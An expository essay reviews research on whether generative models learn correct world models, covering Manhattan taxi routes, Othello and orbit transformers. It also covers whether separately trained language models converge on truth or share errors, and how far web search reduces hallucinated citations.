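*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of accurate prediction without a correct model, using a variant of the game Connect Four. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with room is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 disks, it picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Testing longer sequences of moves would reveal that the program can't tell boards apart, but only if the sequences are legal on one board and not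 on another. For one pair of different boards, some sequences of four moves are legal on only one of them, while about 8.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

They also prove that a model has recovered the rules of such a game if it correctly identifies the legal moves after every possible sequence. So one kind of measurement can be enough in principle. But the proof requires a perfect score, and a score of 99% guarantees very little.

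### Taxi routes and a map of Manhattan

To test this on real streets, Vafa and colleagues took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The training data did not include the map, and the transformers learned only to predict the next direction.

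The researchers trained one model on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and one on random walks through the city. All three models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from their internal activity at least 91% of the time. The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips.

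Vafa and colleagues then used two stricter tests. The first compared routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The driver has the same options after both, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations. The second compared routes that lead to different places. Some sequences of turns are possible after one route but not the other, and the model should identify those sequences. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The results are in percent.

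| Training routes | Same place recognised | Different places told apart | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% chance of a detour per turn | Valid trips, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 |
| Random walks | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The set with simulated traffic had about 14 times as many tokens as the set of shortest routes, and the model trained on it had about 17 times as many parameters, but neither increase helped much. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so they provide no practice in recovering from one. Random walks provide that practice, and the third model, which was trained on them, handled detours far better. It also had nearly three times as much text as the second model, but the earlier increase in text had helped little, which suggests that the variety of routes mattered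 more.

Even the third model had no proper map. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets implied by 6,400 of its routes, using a program that added a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real ones. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. Occasional random errors in the directions couldn't explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

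### Two ways to learn Othello

In the board game Othello, two players place pieces on 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers that predict the next move from the list of moves so far. One had learned from championship games and the other from computer-generated games. Both played legal games when nobody interfered.

The model trained on synthetic games had recovered the state of the board. When two openings led to the same position, it allowed the same continuations 98% of the time, while the model trained on championship games almost never did. When each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the synthetic model still completed 97% of its games legally, compared with 5% for the championship model.

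Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games leave out many positions, and a model can probably predict the moves in them well from patterns of good play. The two models came from earlier work, so Vafa and colleagues couldn't hold the number of games equal, and variety may not be the only cause of the difference between them. But both models were trained only to predict the next move, so a single kind of question can apparently reveal a great deal if the situations are varied enough.

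The researchers found similar gaps in language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating of three people when the clues determined the answer. But when two lists of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### An orbit model without gravity

Planets make a good test because physicists know the law behind their motion. Johannes Kepler could predict their positions from the geometry of ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. The force between two bodies of masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> at a distance *r* is

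*F* = *G* · *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the next position of each body. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. The regression produced a different formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the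 researchers used a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law all five times.

The formulas show that nothing like Newton's law governed the transformer's predictions of force, although it had tracked the planets almost perfectly. They don't show that the transformer had learned five separate laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula for almost any numbers, including bad guesses.

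In a smaller trial, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly. Each received 450 positions along an orbit and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied.

### The inductive bias probe

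A bad result on one new task could come from the way the researchers fine-tuned the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when the examples leave the answer open. If a model has learned the Othello board, it should favour patterns that depend on the board. The probe checks this in six steps:

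1. Choose the world model to test for. In Othello, the state of the world is the position on the board, which players can reach by different sequences of moves.
2. Give every position a random label, 0 or 1, so that the correct label depends only on the position.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences of moves and their labels.
4. Have this copy label sequences that it didn't see in fine-tuning.
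5. Repeat the procedure with new random labels until there are 100 copies, each made from the original model.
6. Take pairs of sequences and check how often the copies give both the same label.

Let *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) be the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset *D* gives to sequence *x*, and let φ(*x*) be the position that *x* leads to. The probe has two scores:

Respecting the state = *P*(*m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) = *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

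Distinguishing states = 1 − *P*(*m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) = *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A model needs to do well on both, since one that gave every position the label 1 would respect the state perfectly without distinguishing between any states. The probe doesn't count correct labels, because the label of a position missing from the examples is random and no learner could know it.

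On Othello, a transformer whose predicted moves were legal 99.9% of the time scored only 0.70 and 0.62. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason when they asked models to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Training to predict the next move had taught the models enough about the board to tell which moves were legal, but much less about the rest of it.

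For orbits, the researchers calculate numerical labels from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They compare the model with an oracle, a predictor that receives these quantities directly. The transformer often gave different answers for solar systems in nearly the same state and similar answers for those in very different states. A low score shows that a model isn't using the proposed state, but finding out what it uses instead takes further tests.

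### From Kepler to Newton

The orbit result could mean that positions alone don't contain enough information to recover Newton's law, or that the transformer was a poor learner for this task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *From Kepler to Newton* by changing three features of the model and its training.

Liu and colleagues started with the coordinates. The original transformer divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token, so it had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours. They examined its weights and found that it had learned this only roughly, with points on a circular orbit scattered into four blurred clouds. A model without reliable distances can't calculate a force that depends on distance. Using fewer intervals helped a great deal, and entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the problem.

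With ordinary numbers, however, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers reduced this buildup by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs.

Finally, the researchers limited how many past positions the model could use. Under Newton's laws, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time step is short. The transformer given only two positions became roughly Newtonian, developing an internal signal that matched the force almost exactly, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. The transformer given 100 positions became roughly Keplerian, matching the force at only about 0.9 but the measurements that define the ellipse at 0.998.

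The Keplerian transformer predicted orbits more accurately because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two transformers by prediction error would therefore reject the one that had learned the force.

The Keplerian model correctly describes the orbits it learned from. In both studies' main simulations, the planets don't pull on each other, so their orbits are ellipses and no further orbit of this kind could be evidence against the model. It would fail in a system of three heavy bodies, where Newton's law still holds but the paths are generally not ellipses.

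### Whether the data or the learner was at fault

Liu and colleagues recovered the force from positions alone, so the data contained the information, and much of the original failure seems to be due to the learner. But they made the task easier by keeping the sun's mass and position fixed, so the model never had to infer a mass. They also knew from Newton's laws that two positions would be enough, which a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know.

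Liu and colleagues' test was also weaker, and they did not repeat the inductive bias probe. Researchers may be able to read a signal from a model's internal activity that the model won't use on a new task. The taxi models also had a readable signal for the current intersection, but their maps were still incoherent.

A later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), did fine-tune planetary models on forces. It kept the 7,000 intervals but tried other changes, such as recording each planet's position relative to its star. The models were scored on how closely the directions of their predicted forces matched the true ones, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The best model scored 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the ordinary one, but was still far from Newton's law. The result came from a single training run.

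Christou and colleagues had more success when they added a second kind of measurement. They also trained the model to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, and the average squared error in predicted position fell from 1.08 to 0.14. The model that predicted positions most accurately used the geometry between bodies, but it conserved angular momentum less well than a similar model without that geometry.

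The clearest evidence about the learner comes from *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026), an experiment that kept the data the same and changed only the task. Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds of 1,024 places connected by moves. In one of them, "right" always undoes "left", so a learner that has seen "left" lead from place 2 to place 1 could infer that "right" leads from 1 to 2. They left 5% of the moves out of training, all of which a learner could infer this way.

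In ordinary training, the model received each place along a path and predicted the next. It learned every move in the training data but did no better than chance on moves omitted from it, even when Detkov and Thomson used larger models, bigger worlds and longer training. They then hid the intermediate places, so the model had to work out where two moves in a row would lead. This made it combine facts that it could previously learn one at a time, and it got at least 93% of the omitted moves right.

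This remedy failed when the rule was that repeating a move a few times led back to the start. In another world, the model got 95% of the missing moves right when they followed directly from ones it had seen, but only 49% when it had to infer another missing move first.

Harder tasks can also introduce new errors. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D because both C and D lead to E. Measuring only the destination doesn't distinguish a legal route from an illegal shortcut. In tests that included the Manhattan taxi data, Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by also tying the model's predictions to its internal state at each intermediate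 step.

Success at a task is weaker evidence of a correct model than accurate prediction is. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied AI agents that control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. Some agents earned high rewards although their internal predictions were poor. When they worked from images, their predictions of the pole's motion drifted from the truth within 0.6 seconds. An agent that sees a new image at every step can correct its course without a good model of what happens later.

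All these systems learned from a much narrower range of data than a language model does. The orbit transformer was trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model is trained on text that states Newton's law and describes tides, satellites and falling objects. On well-covered subjects, a language model's training data therefore include many kinds of measurement, so the orbit result is weak evidence about what a language model has learned about physics. The result is more relevant to fields where nearly all the data come from one type of observation.

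### When more of the same data can't help

In some cases, it is possible to calculate in advance whether more measurements of the same kind will help. Suppose a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, discharges through a resistor. Its voltage after time *t* is

*V*(*t*) = *V*<sub>0</sub> · *e*<sup>−*t*/(*RC*)</sup>,

where *V*<sub>0</sub> is the starting voltage, *R* the resistance and *C* the capacitance. Only the product *RC* affects the result. Doubling *R* and halving *C* gives the same voltage at every moment, so a billion recordings would not reveal either value. One reading of the resistance would settle both.

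*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that detects such cases for AI agents that run experiments. The program calculates how much a slight change in each unknown constant would affect each prediction, and puts the results in a matrix *S*. If some combination of changes **v** leaves every prediction the same, so that *S***v** = 0, the current data usually can't determine those constants. The program then checks whether any other experiment of the same type could determine them.

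The existing data are often good enough. Of 62 systems of equations with unknown constants in a standard benchmark, the program found that 60 needed no new kind of measurement. One needed an experiment with a different starting value. For the last, a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor, no experiment of the permitted type would be enough. These results assume that the form of the equations is known. An agent that also had to discover the equations would face more rival models.

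Shetty and Braga-Neto also examined DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which AI models experiment on invented worlds and explain what they find. In two of the worlds, no permitted experiment could distinguish the explanation that earned full marks from a rival one. All 15 attempts that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed on the explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could distinguish the explanations.

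A thousand daytime catches of a fish species near the shore of a lake fit both the belief that the fish lives there and the belief that it comes there only to feed during the day. A model given all thousand reports could predict the next daytime catch very accurately under either belief. A few nights of netting in deep water would do more to decide between the two than another thousand daytime catches.

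## Whether separately trained models converge on truth or on shared errors

Ten models trained separately on those thousand daytime catches would probably all answer that the fish lives near the shore. Their agreement would add no evidence beyond the reports, since none of the models has learned from a night catch. A reader who accepts Premise 4 of Yudkowsky and Bensinger's argument, that learners corrected by reality converge on the truth, might mistake such agreement for a sign of accuracy.

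Researchers use "convergence" for three different findings. Separately trained models may represent things similarly internally, for instance by placing cats closer to dogs than to trucks, or they may give the same right answers or the same wrong ones. Only shared right answers are evidence that reality corrected the models, but identifying them requires an independent check, which is often impossible where measurement is sparse.

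### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about internal similarity comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and captions are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either should recover that world.

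A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. The numbers of two networks can't be compared directly, but one can compare which inputs each network places close together. In the main test, a vision model received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and a language model received their captions. For each picture and its caption, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. If *N<sub>A</sub>*(*i*) and *N<sub>B</sub>*(*i*) are the *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in models *A* and *B*, the score is

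alignment = average over all *i* of |*N<sub>A</sub>*(*i*) ∩ *N<sub>B</sub>*(*i*)| / *k*.

If two of the ten neighbours of a lighthouse picture are also neighbours of its caption, that item scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average in this test, which is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* items.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more similar to each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes the same tendency among language models, with larger and better-trained ones organising concepts more like Meta's LLaMA3-70B. But the alignment Huh and colleagues measured between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether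 the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. The first reason resembles Bensinger's argument that a defect in one domain tends to show up in others.

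Huh and colleagues also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one observation of each kind, with no loss of information. Certain learners trained to recognise which observations occur together then end up with a similarity between observations *a* and *b* equal to their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*))].

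Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. In an idealized world where every event has a picture and a caption, the pictures and captions have the same frequencies, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities. In the real world, most events have no caption, and people who write about bananas may mention the green ones more than the yellow ones.

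*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but argues that this does not justify inferring a deeper shared reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations.

Huh and colleagues conclude that if scale leads models towards an accurate representation of reality, larger models should hallucinate less. They make this conditional on future training data being a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements. The data on obscure people and small scientific fields don't meet that condition.

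### The dispute over what the models share

Several papers in 2026 questioned how similar separately trained models are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger models can seem more alike without being so. Some similarity measures give higher scores to representations with more numbers in them, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the models have more layers.

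To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores chance alone produces. If τ is the score that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, an observed score *s* becomes

calibrated score = (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ.

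Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment, a global measure that uses the similarities between all the items, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other rather than on the whole arrangement, and they present this as a refinement of the hypothesis, not a refutation.

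In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubted that even shared neighbours are much evidence of convergence. Among 1,024 pictures, a car may have so few similar neighbours that they are the same in both models. Among millions, its nearest neighbours in a vision model might be cars seen from the same angle, while those in a language model might be captions about the same make of car. When they enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between two vision models, or two language models, stayed stable. They also found that alignment rose with language ability but levelled off among recent models.

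*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items into a single network by the shortest possible connections and checked which links two models shared. After calibration, this global measure still rose with model size, but the rise was weaker when the lengths of the links had to match more closely.

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can itself remove the global trend. Chance agreement for the best pair of layers depends on how many independent directions a model's representations use, so calibration lowers some models' scores more than others'. For the LLaMA-1 family, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, calibration did not change the trend's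 direction. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

They also trace at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found to the choice of ten neighbours. The ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer to the starting picture than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the larger test depends on much finer distinctions. Both groups found that overlap stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared in the test by You and colleagues join an item to its nearest neighbour, so that test provides little separate evidence of global agreement.

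Both sides of the dispute can accept that vision and language models share broad categories, but obscure facts usually depend on finer distinctions. For example, two models could both classify an unfamiliar fish as a freshwater species but give different lakes as its habitat.

A perfect alignment score wouldn't show that the arrangement two models share is accurate. If both had learned only from Krestnikov's altered paragraphs, which replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo, they could place all these names in the same positions and both be wrong.

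### Common words and rare ones

If measurement density drives convergence, models should agree more about common things than about rare ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) tested this on English words. The researchers ranked the words by frequency and compared models on 500 at a time, starting with the most common. Alignment fell steadily as the words became rarer. It also fell with rarity when they used only words that all the models treat as single tokens, or only words of one part of speech.

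The loss of alignment was roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the word's frequency. As the number of samples grows, the error of an average shrinks in the same way. On this pattern, a word a hundred times rarer has about ten times as much noise in its representation.

Some of the noise may come from the random numbers a model stores for each word before training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that only the hundred most frequent words ended training with no trace of their starting values. Separately trained models normally start from different random values, so the traces left in less frequent words would make the models differ.

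*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) measured agreement between models separately for each input. Vision models agreed most on typical pictures of a category and least on cluttered or unusual ones. Language models agreed least on technical sentences with rare tokens, but how predictable a sentence was mattered more than how frequent its words were.

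These studies cover words, sentences and pictures rather than facts, and the models that Bangachev and colleagues used had at most 4 billion parameters. No study seems to have compared how separately trained models represent famous and obscure people or places. The results on words suggest that models trained on very little text about a subject will tend to differ from each other. The three chatbots that each invented a different dissertation for Adam Kalai fit this pattern. When models agree on a wrong answer, they probably share something besides a lack of information.

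### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counts how often the two models chose the same wrong option. The data are answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Helm.

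In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) made the same comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Ding used the options each model tends to choose when it is wrong to calculate the level expected by chance.

| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models on Hugging Face (Kim and colleagues) | 42% | 13% |
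| 71 models on Helm (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ding) | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ding) | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (Ding) | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |

The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Ding had very few shared errors to analyze, so these percentages are imprecise, but they agree in direction with the much larger leaderboard study.

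When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the rate of agreement was about 13 percentage points higher on Helm, and about 5 points higher on Hugging Face, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Some models with no known connection also gave the same wrong answers almost every time. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

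Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found similar agreement in a legal system that few benchmarks cover. They gave 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, it isn't directly comparable with the figures above, because a question that only two models failed would score at least 50% whatever they chose.

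The effect on voting is easier to interpret. Letting the 15 models vote gave an accuracy of 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If 15 such models made their errors independently, the chance that at least eight were right would be

sum over *j* from 8 to 15 of C(15, *j*) · 0.75<sup>*j*</sup> · 0.25<sup>15−*j*</sup> ≈ 0.98.

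Errors on the same questions therefore lowered the vote's score by about 14 points. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without the answer key nobody could have known which one to believe. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports that the forecasting errors of three language models are highly correlated. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions, since settled, from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they behave like "a single oracle with noise".

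That conclusion needs better evidence, because the same outcome is part of every model's error. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The correlation between their errors is then

0.25/(0.25 + 0.2<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.86,

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. Two people guessing at random could therefore have a higher correlation than the three models did. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

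### Letter preferences

Models also have habits unrelated to a question's subject, such as preferring the option marked "A". Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined whether such habits can look like shared gaps in knowledge. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, they should get the questions that require it wrong, while models that have it should get them right. Ali gave 24 models 500 questions and looked for groups of questions that fit this pattern, after adjusting for differences in the models' overall accuracy.

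The strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the groups changed with the letters rather than staying with the questions. Much of the effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then counted a model as correct on a question only if it chose the right answer in all four positions. The grouping that remained was barely significant and depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

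This is a good reason not to attribute every pattern in errors to missing knowledge, but it doesn't refute the findings on shared wrong answers. Ali recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, not which wrong option the model chose. A letter preference would have to be very strong to explain the Helm result. Two models choosing independently among three wrong options would agree 60% of the time only if each put about three quarters of its wrong answers on the same option. Ding took each model's letter preferences into account and still calculated chance agreement at only 27% to 38%.

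### Why models share errors

Shared training text is the most obvious explanation. All the major developers train on large parts of the public internet, so a myth or a wrong date that is common there reaches every model. Spiro suggests that models also inherit people's habits of judgement from this text. Across five broad topics, the pattern of human forecasting errors from before ChatGPT correlated at 0.87 with the pattern of the models' errors, but five topics are very few, and the shared outcomes also inflate this correlation.

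Developers also use similar architectures and post-training, and some build new models on existing ones. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may make models more alike for reasons unrelated to reality. This probably explains part of the leaderboard results, but not why more accurate models from different companies share more errors. In the Colombian study, models with similar scores also gave more similar answers, whichever company made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

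Some wrong options on multiple-choice tests attract any learner who knows the general rule but not the exception, and examiners write them for that purpose. A weak model that guesses at random spreads its errors over all the wrong options, while a stronger one that has learned the rule picks the wrong option that follows from it. As models improve, their random errors disappear and these options make up more of the errors that remain. More accurate models could therefore agree more on their errors without becoming more alike in any other way.

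Flawed questions have a similar effect. Suppose the answer key is wrong on five questions in a hundred, and every model gives the true answer to those five and is marked wrong. Two weak models might both fail another 27 questions and choose the same wrong option on nine of them by chance, so they agree on 14 of 32 joint errors, or 44%. Two strong models might both fail only three others and agree on one, so they agree on six of eight, or 75%. Five of those six shared answers are true.

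Both studies whose questions can be inspected probably contain flawed ones. On one of Ding's questions, all four models chose D while the key gave B. One of the Colombian questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and others relied on documents the models never received or on a ruling later than their training text. But only five of the 305 Colombian questions were missed by every model, so flaws in so few questions can't explain most of the shared errors there.

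Nobody has yet separated these causes by experiment. One could train several models from scratch on texts that don't overlap and compare their errors on questions with carefully checked answer keys. Agreement on wrong answers should fall sharply if shared text is the main cause, but mostly persist if the main cause is attractive wrong options.

### What agreement is worth where nobody can check

The value of agreement between two models depends on how often both are right and on how their errors are distributed. Let *R* be the share of questions that both get right, *W* the share that both get wrong, and *s* the chance that they give the same answer when both are wrong. Then

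*P*(right, given the same answer) = *R*/(*R* + *W* · *s*).

In a well-documented field, *R* might be 0.8 and *W* 0.1. With *s* at 0.6, as on Helm, an answer both models give is right 93% of the time. In a thinly documented field, *R* might be 0.2 and *W* 0.6. With the same *s*, a shared answer is right only 36% of the time. A tester who measured how often shared answers are right on tax law and assumed the same rate for an obscure branch of botany could be badly misled.

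Birthdays are different because each has 364 possible wrong dates. If two models guess independently among them, *s* is about 1/364, and with *R* at 0.2 and *W* at 0.6, a shared date is right more than 99% of the time. Agreement on an arbitrary fact can therefore be good evidence that both models learned it from a record. But if the only record is wrong and both models learned it, *s* is close to 1. In the case of the fish in the wrong lake, fifteen models could give the same wrong answer because of one paper.

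Models can also agree without any record to draw on, as they probably did on the nonexistent article credited to Ben Williamson. Invented titles have much less room to vary than invented dates.

Unanimity among many models is stronger evidence than agreement between two. There were 95 Colombian questions that all 15 models answered correctly and only five that all of them got wrong. Unanimous answers were therefore right at least 95% of the time, which is higher than the best model's overall accuracy. But these were exam questions with a documented legal basis, and the ones the models agreed on were presumably among the easiest.

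Repeated answers from one model are less reliable. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 answered each of many science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement less often, but when it did, its answer was wrong 36% of the time.

Shared errors also affect training, because developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of using a grader's own answers as the answer key. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared errors as correct. They also marked down better models on questions the graders got wrong. In post-training, a grader like this would reward a model for sharing its errors and penalise it for correcting them.

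## Whether a model can make the missing measurements itself

A grader that shares a model's errors can't correct them, but a capable system doesn't have to depend on a grader. If it doubts that a fish lives near the shore, it could look for other papers, calculate whether the shallow water stays cool enough, or have someone put nets in deep water at night. In Bensinger's version of the argument, the system can already seek out new information. On this view, sparse measurement is a temporary problem, because a system that can investigate will make whatever measurements it needs.

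How far this works depends largely on what a check costs. The times below are rough.

| Kind of check | Example of a question | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Does this cited paper exist? | Seconds or minutes |
| Computation | Does this proof hold? | Minutes to days |
| Laboratory experiment | Does this protein attach to its target? | Weeks or months |
| Waiting | Is this drug still safe after ten years of use? | Years |
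| None known | What did a certain baker eat on 3 July 1850? | – |

### Looking it up

Models that can search the web can now answer nearly all short questions whose answers are well documented. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, got 95.1% of SimpleQA right. About 3% of the answers in the test's key are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

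Their own test is much harder. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions. Outside programming, a judging program extracts factual claims from the answers, looks up the cited sources and reads them. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, a whole answer fails if it contains an invented package or function. These are the failure rates in percent:

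| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude with programming. Search was much better at preventing false references than false descriptions of real ones. On research questions, it reduced Claude's bad references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and claims that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with search, the source didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

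Better tools can fix that, and both models are about a year old, so these rates are probably too high for current systems. The judge may also have marked some claims as failures by mistake. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of the verdicts about content, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. And a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it.

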